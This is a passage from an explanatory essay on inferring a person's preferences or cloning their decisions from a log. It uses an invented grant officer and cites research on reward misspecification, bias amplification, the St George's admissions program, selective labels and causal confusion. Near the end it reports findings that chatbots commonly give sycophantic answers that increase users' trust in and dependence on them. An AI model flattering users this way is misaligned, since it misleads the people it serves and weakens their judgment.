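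This happens because some changes to a reward leave behavior untouched. Let Φ(s) be a bonus for being in situation s, such as having plenty of money left, which the person has to give back on leaving it. The new reward is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation. Over time the bonuses and repayments cancel, so the best decisions stay the same, and the system can't tell from the log whether the bonus is there. But they cancel only at the right discount rate. If the system assumes 0.95 and the officer's rate is 0.94, a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at every step. With Φ at 1,000 for some situations, the remainder is 10, which would swamp ordinary rewards of around 1.

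This is a worst case, not a forecast, because an algorithm need not add a bonus of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance could avoid the problem, if the true reward is still among the candidates.

Small errors in estimating the policy can also have large effects. If the officer approves 50.1% of some group of requests and the system estimates 49.9%, it gets the direction of her preference wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the noisy-choice model and a wide range of others, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. How much this matters depends on β. If the officer chooses carefully, a rate so close to 50% means that she hardly cares and the mistake does her little harm, but if she chooses carelessly, she may care a great deal.

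### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper packet, which contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

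A system could misread the officer's refusal of the brass band in the same way. If it assumes that she considered a $3,000 grant to rent the instruments, it will infer that she would rather give the band nothing. In fact, the idea of renting came up only when she telephoned.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava, and gave a robot incorrect information about which routes the person could have chosen. The median loss was zero for each type of error they tested. They also prove that when the person would make the same choice from either set of options, the effects of assuming too many options and too few cancel out on average.

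Losses were much larger for one type of case, in which the person's real options and the options the robot assumed overlapped, each set contained options that the other lacked, and the best option appeared only in the robot's set. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the other types, and the largest was 24.7. Suppose the officer has two festival bids, at $9,000 and $9,500, and takes the cheaper one. If the system's list of bids is $9,000, $5,000 and $4,000, she appears to have chosen the most expensive, and the system infers that she likes spending money. Adding the $9,500 bid to the list would have given it some evidence against this. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot should lean toward assuming too many options.

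### Building in known biases

One response is to include people's typical mistakes in the model of the chooser. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for time-inconsistency, the habit of making plans and then abandoning them.

They model time-inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which can divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. With this formula, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. A month earlier, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

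In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town three times looking for a place to eat, and ends up at a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that doesn't account for time-inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. Their model also allows for the possibility that the person set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation on the way, or took a detour to avoid the temptation. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe.

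This shows that a model can reason about temptation roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence that the model can identify what someone really wants, because it was judged against other people's guesses, which were almost evenly split.

The same approach can account for other limits. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act and then plan again, so a system can recognize a person's goal even when the person fails to reach it. Jarrett and colleagues infer biased beliefs and limits on reasoning together, but the analyst still decides which factors to fix in advance and which to learn from the data.

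This assumes that the right bias is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

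### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system knows what the person wants in some tasks.

They tested this on simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or time-inconsistent, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the system then inferred what they wanted. The score was the share of the possible reward that an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred wishes.

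Learning the biases helped: the method that knew the rewards for some tasks scored 89.5% on average, compared with 79.7% when the same kind of network assumed that everyone was noisily rational and 67.0% when it assumed that everyone was optimal. But a neural network is an imprecise planner. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the gain from learning the biases.

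The detailed results favor learning more than this suggests. The exact planner, which assumed an optimal person, beat the learning method by 5 to 15 points for everyone without noise. With noisy people, it did worse in five of six cases, and in one of them it scored 9% against the learning method's 91%. Real people are noisy, and which method is better seems to depend on how noisy the person is.

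The experiment also illustrates Christiano's point about accuracy. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Method | Moves predicted on new grids | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner that starts out close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned planner with no such starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that predicted the person's moves best learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The exact planner's predictions look poor partly because several moves are often equally good. Still, if a foundation chose between these methods by how well they predicted the officer's decisions, it would pick the worst one for acting on her wishes.

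### Irrational choices as evidence

A bias can even help a system infer what a person wants, if the system understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a driver who plans far ahead with one who is short-sighted. The far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes to go fast. The short-sighted driver does the same if she prefers to go slowly, but if she likes speed she starts to overtake, which reveals her preference.

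Noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational officer would approve every request that she even slightly preferred to approve, so her log would show which option she preferred each time but not how strongly. If she sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake, her approval rates also reflect the strength of her preferences. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect ones.

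"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" reports simulations of eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, where a system inferred what a simulated person wanted from their choices. For every kind except one based on loss aversion, some degree of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, as long as the system had the right model of the person and enough data. When the system wrongly treated a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

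This is encouraging, but the system needs the right model of the person's irrationality. In a simulation, the researchers choose the bias. Chan and colleagues say they used simulations because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and because there is no independent record of what a real person wants. A system might use the time of day of each decision, if the log records it, as a sign that the officer was rushing.

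Information from outside the log can supply some of what is missing. The foundation's written rules describe its goals, and the officer may say that she was rushed in March or confirm that a few decisions show what she wants. Using this information means assuming the rules are up to date and that she judges her own decisions well. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that even the order of the questions can change what they say about their values.

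### When inferred preferences carry over better than a clone

Mindermann and Armstrong list the usual reasons for learning a reward instead of a policy. A reward is often shorter and more robust. A system can also use it to do better than the person or to act in a new environment, whereas a clone relies only on the person's old decisions.

Suppose the officer believes newcomers who ask for $8,000 succeed 60% of the time, and she values a success at 4 and a failure at −8. The expected value of funding one is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, so she declines. Then the foundation starts paying in installments, which changes the value of a failure to −2. The expected value rises to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. A system that has inferred these values will start approving such requests, while a clone whose only input is "newcomer, $8,000" will keep declining them.

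The inferred preferences do better here because they concern outcomes, which still matter after the payment rules change. But the system must also understand what installments do and have correctly explained the old refusals. If the officer refused because she dislikes dealing with newcomers, installments make no difference to her, and the clone will predict her decisions correctly.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate show that even with a correct model of the chooser, no standard method guarantees that the reward it infers will still lead to the right behavior once actions have different consequences, as they do under installments. A different starting point, such as an officer having only a fifth of her budget left in July, is harmless in theory, but this result assumes that the system already knows what she would do in every situation. Her log contains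 no such July, so the system has to assume something about the form of her preferences, for example that they depend only on the money spent, the number of people helped and the risk of failure.

A clone is safer when new requests resemble old ones and the aim is to predict what the officer would do, because it needs no theory of why she decided as she did. It will also copy her consistent mistakes. With installments, what the system should do depends on whether she feared losing the money or disliked newcomers. The old log fits both explanations, so the system needs other evidence, and the simplest way to get it may be to ask her.

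## What happens to biases and inconsistencies in the log?

Suppose 80 of the officer's 400 requests are borderline. The amounts and the applicants' records are similar, and she could reasonably approve or reject each one. She approved 24 of the 40 requests from towns (60%) and 18 of the 40 from villages (45%). The difference may be due to bias, a considered preference or chance.

### How a lean becomes a rule

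If nothing but the place distinguishes these requests in the log, a clone trained with log loss will give approval a probability of 0.60 for towns and 0.45 for villages. This summarizes her decisions accurately. The result then depends on how the system turns the probabilities into decisions:

| Who decides | Town requests approved | Village requests approved | Agreement with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
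| The officer | 24 of 40 | 18 of 40 | |
| A system that takes the likelier decision | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 46 of 80 |
| A system that samples | about 24 of 40 | about 18 of 40 | about 41 of 80 |

A system that always takes the officer's more likely decision never funds a borderline village request, which widens a gap of 15 percentage points to 100. A system that samples its decisions keeps the gap at about 15 points, but it agrees with her less often because it decides each request by a random draw. If the foundation chose between the two by how often they agree with the officer, it would pick the first.

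The lean may be due to chance. Even if she treated both groups alike, about one log in five would show a gap at least this large, and the system would turn that gap into a rule.

The effect shrinks when the log records more of what determines her decisions. Suppose it also shows whether the applicant attached a price quote, and she approves 90% of borderline requests with a quote and 15% of those without, wherever they come from. If 24 of the town requests and 16 of the village requests have quotes, her approval rates match the 60% and 45% in the log. A system that takes the likelier decision now approves only the requests with quotes, so the gap between town and village is 20 points instead of 100.

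Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found the same dependence on noise in an experiment. Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments and tested it on 300 new sets. They then repeated the training with artificial labels that had the same small lean but more or less noise:

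| Training labels | Labels that were correct | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's judgments | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 53% | 100% |

When the labels were random, the faces did not help predict them, and the best guess was always "more sad". People's judgments were noisy but not random, and the network amplified their lean toward "more sad" from 3 points to 15.

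### The same rows as evidence of values

Preference inference starts from the same approval rates. In the noisy-choice formula, 60% corresponds to a βΔ of 0.41 and 45% to −0.20. A system that treats the officer as equally careful with both groups will infer that she prefers to fund borderline town requests and decline borderline village ones.

If the system simply acts on these values, it will approve all the town requests and none of the village ones, like the clone that picks the more likely decision. But it can also apply them to choices she never made. Suppose it infers from the rest of the log that serving ten more children adds 0.3 to a project's value. Coming from a village then lowers a project's value as much as serving 20 fewer children, so the system will prefer a town project to a village project that serves 15 more. If asked where to advertise the grants, it may suggest the towns.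 A clone trained only on approvals and refusals can't extend the preference for towns to advertising.

The inference changes if the system's model of the chooser includes the right bias. When the model from Evans and colleagues infers that a walker set out for the vegetarian cafe and gave in to temptation at the donut store on the way, it can also estimate how strongly the walker prefers the cafe. The walker must value the cafe more than the donuts, or they wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or they would have kept going.

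Perhaps village applicants more often write by hand, and the officer finds handwriting tiring to read. A model that included this could explain her refusals without assuming that she cares less about villages, but someone would have to think of including it.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applicants. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone, and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed. Franglen was an assessor himself and wanted to save time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff assessed applicants.

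*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes a process much like policy capturing. Franglen analyzed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum reports the same figure as a rate of agreement, from a year when both the program and the assessors graded the applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

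The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Some staff knew. Internal reviewers noticed that the program took account of names and places of birth, but Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who had worked on discrimination for years, tells the rest of the story in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about the program, and his manager told him to keep them confidential in case Collier heard. Collier had seen handwritten numbers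 on the forms of students he interviewed, and he wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected people. The one reply he received didn't address his concerns.

In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was using the program. He asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37. High scores were bad, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference matches the 15 points for a name plus the three for being a woman. When Franglen came in, Collier told him that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

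The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. St George's later offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that Franglen's program only reproduced the bias already in the selectors' decisions. That may be true, but the agreement figure can't establish it. Suppose the panel also denied 60 applicants an interview because of bias, and another program copied the panel perfectly except that it ignored sex and race. It would have interviewed those 60 and, if the number of interviews was fixed, turned away 60 others. It would still have agreed with the panel on 94% of 2,000 applicants, within the range that persuaded the school to rely on Franglen's program. A program with a high rate of agreement could therefore be as biased as the panel, less biased, or somewhat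 more biased.

Comparing the school with others would not have exposed the problem either, because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Collier got his evidence by running the same application through the program twice with only the sex and race changed. That test is quick to run on a program, but to run it on the panel he would have had to slip disguised duplicates in among the real applications.

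### How often experts contradict themselves

Franglen had good reason to worry about inconsistency. In *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed two studies in which medical experts diagnosed the same images twice, months apart. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), examiners compared pairs of fingerprints they had already judged, without being told the pairs were repeats.

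| Experts | Time between decisions | Same decision both times |
|---|---|---|
| 102 radiologists, mammograms | 3 to 9 months | 79% |
| 13 physicians, images of the spine | 3 months | 87% |
| 72 fingerprint examiners, prints from the same finger | about 7 months | 90% |
| The same examiners, prints from different fingers | about 7 months | 86% |

The invented officer's 82% is in the same range, but individuals can differ widely. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection*, a test of a diagnostic aid, five clinicians each made 40 yes-or-no referral decisions twice and agreed with themselves between 75% and 98% of the time. Some tasks allow much greater consistency. In *Bone age assessment*, experts' repeated estimates of the age of children's bones correlated at 0.91 to 0.97.

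Litvinova and colleagues explain inconsistency with a simple model. An expert looks at a case, notices a handful of cues and goes with the majority of them. On another day the expert may notice different ones. If P is the probability of one of the two decisions, the probability of deciding differently the second time is

I = 2P(1 − P)

The chance that a person decides the same case differently the second time is 10% when P is 0.95 and 48% when P is 0.6. As the model predicts, experts changed their minds most on the cases that divided their colleagues. How often they changed their minds varied much more from case to case than from expert to expert. So noise is likely to be concentrated in borderline requests, where always taking the likelier decision amplifies a lean the most.

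The formula also suggests a test. If the officer has a 60% chance of approving each borderline town request, she should reverse 48% of her decisions when she sees the requests again. If she is instead responding to price quotes, as in the earlier example, she should reverse only about 21%. The foundation could infer from a low reversal rate that the log is missing a column.

Some expert errors are noise and others are stable. When Ulery and colleagues retested the fingerprint examiners on same-finger pairs they had wrongly judged to come from different fingers, the examiners repeated 30% of the errors.

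*Why do reviewers disagree?* used 134,000 reviews from four grant funders and found that disagreement came mainly from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, and much less from some reviewers being harsher than others. Correcting for a reviewer's general strictness would therefore leave most of the disagreement.

### When the person has changed their mind

Suppose the officer's log covers five years, with 100 first-time applicants each year. She approved 30 a year for the first four years. Then she visited some of the projects she had funded, was impressed, and approved 70 in the fifth year.

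A clone trained on all five years will estimate that she approves 38% of newcomers. If it always picks the more likely decision, it will keep declining all of them and agree with her on only 30 in 100. Even if she keeps approving 70% and the foundation retrains the clone every year, the clone won't start approving newcomers until she has held her new view for longer than her old one. Preference inference similarly infers a mild reluctance to fund newcomers (a βΔ of −0.49), when she was quite reluctant before (−0.85) and is now just as strongly in favor (0.85).

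The obvious remedy is to give recent rows more weight. In training, the system multiplies each row's log-probability by a weight that halves after a fixed period, the half-life. For a system trained at the end of the fifth year, treating all the rows from one year as equally old, the results are:

| Weighting | Estimated approval of newcomers | Equivalent number of equally weighted rows |
|---|---|---|
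| All years equal | 38% | 500 |
| Half-life of one year | 51% | 282 |
| Half-life of six months | 60% | 166 |
| Last year only | 70% | 100 |

Discounting old decisions faster brings the estimate closer to her current rate of 70%, but leaves less data. If she had never changed her mind, using only the last year would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points. The loss is worse for small groups such as the borderline village requests, because with fewer decisions the model is more likely to learn a chance imbalance as a rule.

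Giving recent decisions more weight also assumes that her latest view is the right one to follow. She may have become more generous because she learned something or because she got tired of writing refusals. The corn judges' taste for rough kernels developed gradually around 1900, so a model that favored recent judgments would have learned the fashion sooner. Some reversals don't reflect a new preference, as when a person resolves to quit smoking every January and abandons the resolution by March. With a short half-life, the model would reach a different conclusion about that person depending on the month it was trained.

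Repeating cases can at least help separate a change of mind from noise. The foundation could disguise 100 newcomer requests from the second year and put them back in her pile. If each had a 30% chance of approval then and has the same chance now, about 21 refusals should become approvals and about 21 approvals should become refusals. If the chance is now 70%, those numbers should be about 49 and 9. Reversals that mostly go one way indicate that her standards have changed, but not whether the new standards are better.

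### What could separate a bias from a preference?

Two officers could have identical logs, each approving 60% of borderline requests from towns and 45% of those from villages. The first thinks village projects are just as worthwhile, but is unknowingly put off by their often handwritten applications. The second deliberately leaves some village requests to another fund that supports villages in the region. The first would want a system to remove the gap in approval rates, while the second would want to keep it.

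Any method that uses only the log receives the same input for both officers, so it must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. Mindermann and Armstrong proved a general version of this result for preferences. Giving recent rows more weight doesn't help, because both officers have the same recent rows. Repeated cases don't help either if both officers would decide them the same way. Even a test like Collier's, with the village changed to a town, would show only that the place affects the decision. At St George's, the scores of 19 and 37 were proof of discrimination because the law forbade selecting students by race, and the law was not in the panel's past decisions.

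A language model might still flag the bias because its training data includes a lot about unfair treatment. But it would then be applying a standard that comes from that data and that the officer may not share.

Outcome data can provide a standard if it measures what the person cares about. Suppose the foundation funds all 80 borderline requests and the village projects do as well as the town ones. The first officer now has a reason to drop the lean, but the second does not, because she never thought village projects were worse.

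Rules that the person states are a more direct standard. If the first officer said that she treats towns and villages alike, the lean would count as a mistake. But people often describe their own policies poorly, as the professors who set salaries did, though they are better at recognizing them. Doherty and colleagues describe an experiment in which accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers. Eleven of the students later tried to pick out their own fitted weights from those of 40 students, and seven succeeded, though each had only a one in 40 chance of guessing correctly. The foundation could likewise show the officer her fitted policy, including the weight on villages, and ask whether she stands by it.

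The salary study also created a standard for detecting bias. Roose and Doherty wanted to know whether Bowling Green State University underpaid women. They had 42 faculty members set salaries for 175 profiles that did not show gender, with 25 of the profiles repeated to check consistency. They fitted an equation to each judge's decisions, applied the equations to 349 real faculty members and compared the average result with what the university paid them. The comparison indicated a modest sex bias, and the university adjusted some salaries.

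A standard like this can itself be biased. The equations used 28 facts about education and performance. If women had received fewer chances to build up a strong record, the equations would have assigned them lower pay because of their weaker records. Hiding gender from the judges doesn't correct for this, because it removes only gender's direct effect on them.

### When the model changes the person

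So far the officer's decisions have shaped the model. If she reads its recommendations every day, the influence may also go the other way.

In the second part of the face experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed the biased network's answers to 50 new people. Each person judged a set of faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them, compared with 11% in a group that saw other people's answers. More importantly, their first answers changed too. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to an average of 56.3% over the 300 trials with the network, and to 61.4% in the last block.

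People who saw human answers did not drift, partly because those answers were less biased. When participants believed that the network's answers came from a person, they still became more biased, but by less, reaching 55.3%.

The effect can also be beneficial. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high pushed participants' estimates up by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong.

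Suppose the officer's clone recommends approving every borderline request from towns and none from villages, and that each year her own approval rates move a tenth of the way toward its recommendations. After three years she will approve 71% of the town requests and 33% of the village ones. The gap will have grown from 15 points to 38, and the next round of training will include her new decisions. Giving more weight to recent rows would make this worse, because the clone has influenced those decisions most.

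Glickman and Sharot did not run this second round, in which a network learns from the people it has biased. They also did not establish how long the effect lasts. An officer with a written policy and time to think may be harder to sway than someone who has seen 12 faces for half a second.

In later work on chatbots, Dohnány et al. propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other over many conversations, which they call "bidirectional belief amplification". They are concerned with vulnerable users and mental illness, and their idea is so far more a framework than a measured effect. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers are common across leading models. In experiments, such answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts,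 and increased their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. A clone that predicts the officer well will usually agree with her, even without flattering her, and she may come to trust it because it agrees.

Deciding before she sees the recommendation would not be enough to protect her judgment, since participants in the face experiment did that and still drifted. Her decisions from before she had the clone are a useful baseline because it could not have influenced them. But if her approvals of village requests later fall, the log alone won't show whether the clone caused the change.

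## How does the way decisions are recorded change what is learned?

Some questions can't be answered from the officer's log because of how the foundation keeps it. The logging process determines which requests reach her, what the log records about them and what form her answer takes. It also determines whether she knows a model will learn from her and whether she sees a suggestion before deciding. Any of these can change what a system learns, even if her judgment stays the same.

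### Requests that never reach the officer

The assistant screens out 600 of the 1,000 requests. Suppose the assistant keeps a list of everything that came in, sorted by type of applicant:

| Applicant | Received | Forwarded | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered charities | 400 | 360 | 234 |
| Informal groups | 400 | 40 | 6 |
| Individuals | 200 | 0 | |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 240 |

The officer approved 60% of what she read, but she would approve a smaller share of everything from charities and groups. She saw nine in ten of the charities' requests and approved 65% of them. She saw only one in ten of the informal groups' requests and approved 15%. The standard correction gives each row a weight of

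w = 1 / P(forwarded | type)

Each row from an informal group then counts ten times, and each row from a charity counts 10/9 times. The 6 approvals for informal groups become 60 and the 234 for charities become 260, so the estimate is 320 approvals out of 800, or 40%.

Counting a row ten times doesn't add information. The 15% still comes from 40 decisions, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the 400 weighted rows carry about as much information as 144 equally weighted ones. A clone that takes the applicant's type as an input can learn the 15% without weights. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit every type well, because it concentrates training on the types that are common in the incoming mail.

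Weighting can correct the data only if every case has some chance of entering it, which statisticians call the positivity assumption. The individuals had no chance, so the formula would divide by zero. The officer might approve all 200 of them or none, so her approval rate for the full 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. A clone will still produce a probability for an individual's request by extending what it learned from charities and groups. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such an extrapolation may be wrong.

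Weighting also requires that, within each type, the assistant's choice is unrelated to what the officer would decide. If the assistant forwarded the 40 groups with the best cover letters, the officer would probably approve fewer than 15% of the other 360, and this would not show in the weighted results. The foundation could avoid both problems by having the assistant forward a few randomly chosen requests of every type and record the odds of selection. Twenty requests from individuals would add 5% to the officer's reading.

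This matters little if the clone replaces the officer and the assistant keeps screening requests, but it matters a great deal if the foundation gives the clone all 1,000.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

The foundation finds out how a project went only if the officer funded it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant will return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

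This problem arises when the foundation wants to know whether a model decides better than the officer, or whether the village projects she declined would have done as well as the town ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it doesn't affect someone who only wants to predict the human decision, because the log contains a decision for every case the person saw.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but it had no such record when an officer refused a loan that the system would have approved.

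Suppose that 180 of the officer's 240 funded projects succeeded. A model also picks 240 of the 400 requests. She funded 190 of its picks, and 150 of those succeeded. She declined the other 50, so the log has no outcomes for them. The model's picks could include anywhere from 150 to 200 successes, and nobody can tell from the log whether it beats her 180. The width of that range equals the number of requests that the model would approve and she declined.

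Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, avoids this problem. It requires several people who decide similar cases, some more generous than others, so it can't be used for an officer who works alone. If an officer funded 240 requests and a colleague funded 280 of 400 similar ones, the foundation knows how all 280 turned out. The model drops the 40 it considers least promising, which leaves 240. The foundation can then compare the number of failures among these with the number among the officer's 240, without guessing how any unfunded project would have turned out.

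De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the decisions themselves to fill in some missing outcomes. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, and the data included it only for reports that workers had sent for investigation. When a model of the workers' decisions gave a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers assumed that the child would not have needed placement.

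This did not change the overall accuracy measured on the real data, because workers rarely screened out reports so predictably. It helped in a partly simulated version, where the researchers had set up the data so that the confident refusals were correct. The method assumes that consistent experts are right, but the corn judges show that consistent experts can be wrong. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. A foundation can observe some of the missing outcomes by funding a few declined requests by lottery, though a child-welfare office would find a similar experiment harder.

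### Information the officer had and the log lacks

Suppose the officer phones every newcomer who asks for $8,000 and funds the half who have thought their project through. The log doesn't record the call, so these applicants' rows are identical except that half are marked approved. A clone that learns all it can from these rows approves each applicant with probability 0.5, and so funds unprepared applicants as often as prepared ones.

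*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a similar example about driving. A drone records the speeds and positions of cars on a highway, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver reacts to. In the paper's numerical version, the driver always scores 1, but a policy that perfectly reproduces the recorded behavior scores 0.5 on average.

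They also worked out when a system can match a person's results despite missing inputs. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from every cause to its effect:

1. Let X be the decision and Y the result. Remove the arrows that lead out of X, so that the decision no longer affects anything.
2. Look for a set Z of inputs, all available to the system, such that X and Y are unrelated once Z is fixed. In symbols, Y ⊥ X | Z.
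3. If such a set exists, a clone that uses those inputs will do as well as the person on average. If there is none, no policy has that guarantee.

The telephone call fails the test because what the applicant says is related to both the officer's decision and the project's outcome. If she wrote the relevant answers into the log, the call would pass. An attractive letterhead that sways her but has no connection with a project's success would pass even if the log had no column for it. A clone that has never seen a letterhead would then get results as good as hers, though it would often fund different applicants.

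The test is therefore about results, not agreement with the person. It depends on the diagram, which someone has to draw from knowledge of how the officer works, because the log doesn't show what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues show that even when the test fails, the particular probabilities in the data sometimes make imitation possible.

The log may also reflect influences that the officer didn't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline tickets as an example. Experts set a profit margin using information about the season and coming events that is missing from the data. The final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. A system that imitates the experts should try to reconstruct what they knew about demand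 and ignore the fluctuations in cost.

In the grant officer's case, suppose the finance department trims all grants for a few months when cash is short, and the log records only the amounts paid. Trimming in March leaves more of the grants budget for April, when the department is still trimming. A clone would learn that the officer gives less when she has more money left.

Shao and colleagues assume that such a disturbance adds to the expert's choice and dies out after k steps. Records from before then can't be related to the current disturbance, but they still carry some information about things like the season. The system therefore looks for a policy π whose errors average out to zero whatever those older records contain:

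E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here, aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the history up to that point. In a simulation of ticket pricing with 40 chains of 500 decisions, ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, even when it used the whole history. The new method came closest to the expert, but most of its lead over the next-best method disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because records that old contain little about current demand. The value of k generally can't be verified from the data, and Shao and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in healthcare. A foundation that records both the amount the officer chose and the amount it paid doesn't need the method.

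### Columns that predict too well

Recording more information about each decision can also make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking very well in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

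A grant log might have a column for the agreement number, which the foundation assigns only after an approval. A clone trained with that column would match every past decision but decline every new request, because new requests have no agreement number yet. Someone would soon notice this. The problem with a column for last year's decision is harder to notice. If applicants rarely change much, the officer will usually decide as she did before, and the clone may learn to repeat the previous decision. It will score well on her log, but once it works alone, one mistaken refusal can lead it to refuse the same applicant every year.

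De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in several simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to what the copy could see. In the video game Pong, the copy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, and then played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on simulated driving, which compared a copy that saw the car's recent path with one that didn't:

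| | With the recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Human interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Testing a clone on held-out rows from the same log will not reveal the problem, because the misleading column is just as informative there.

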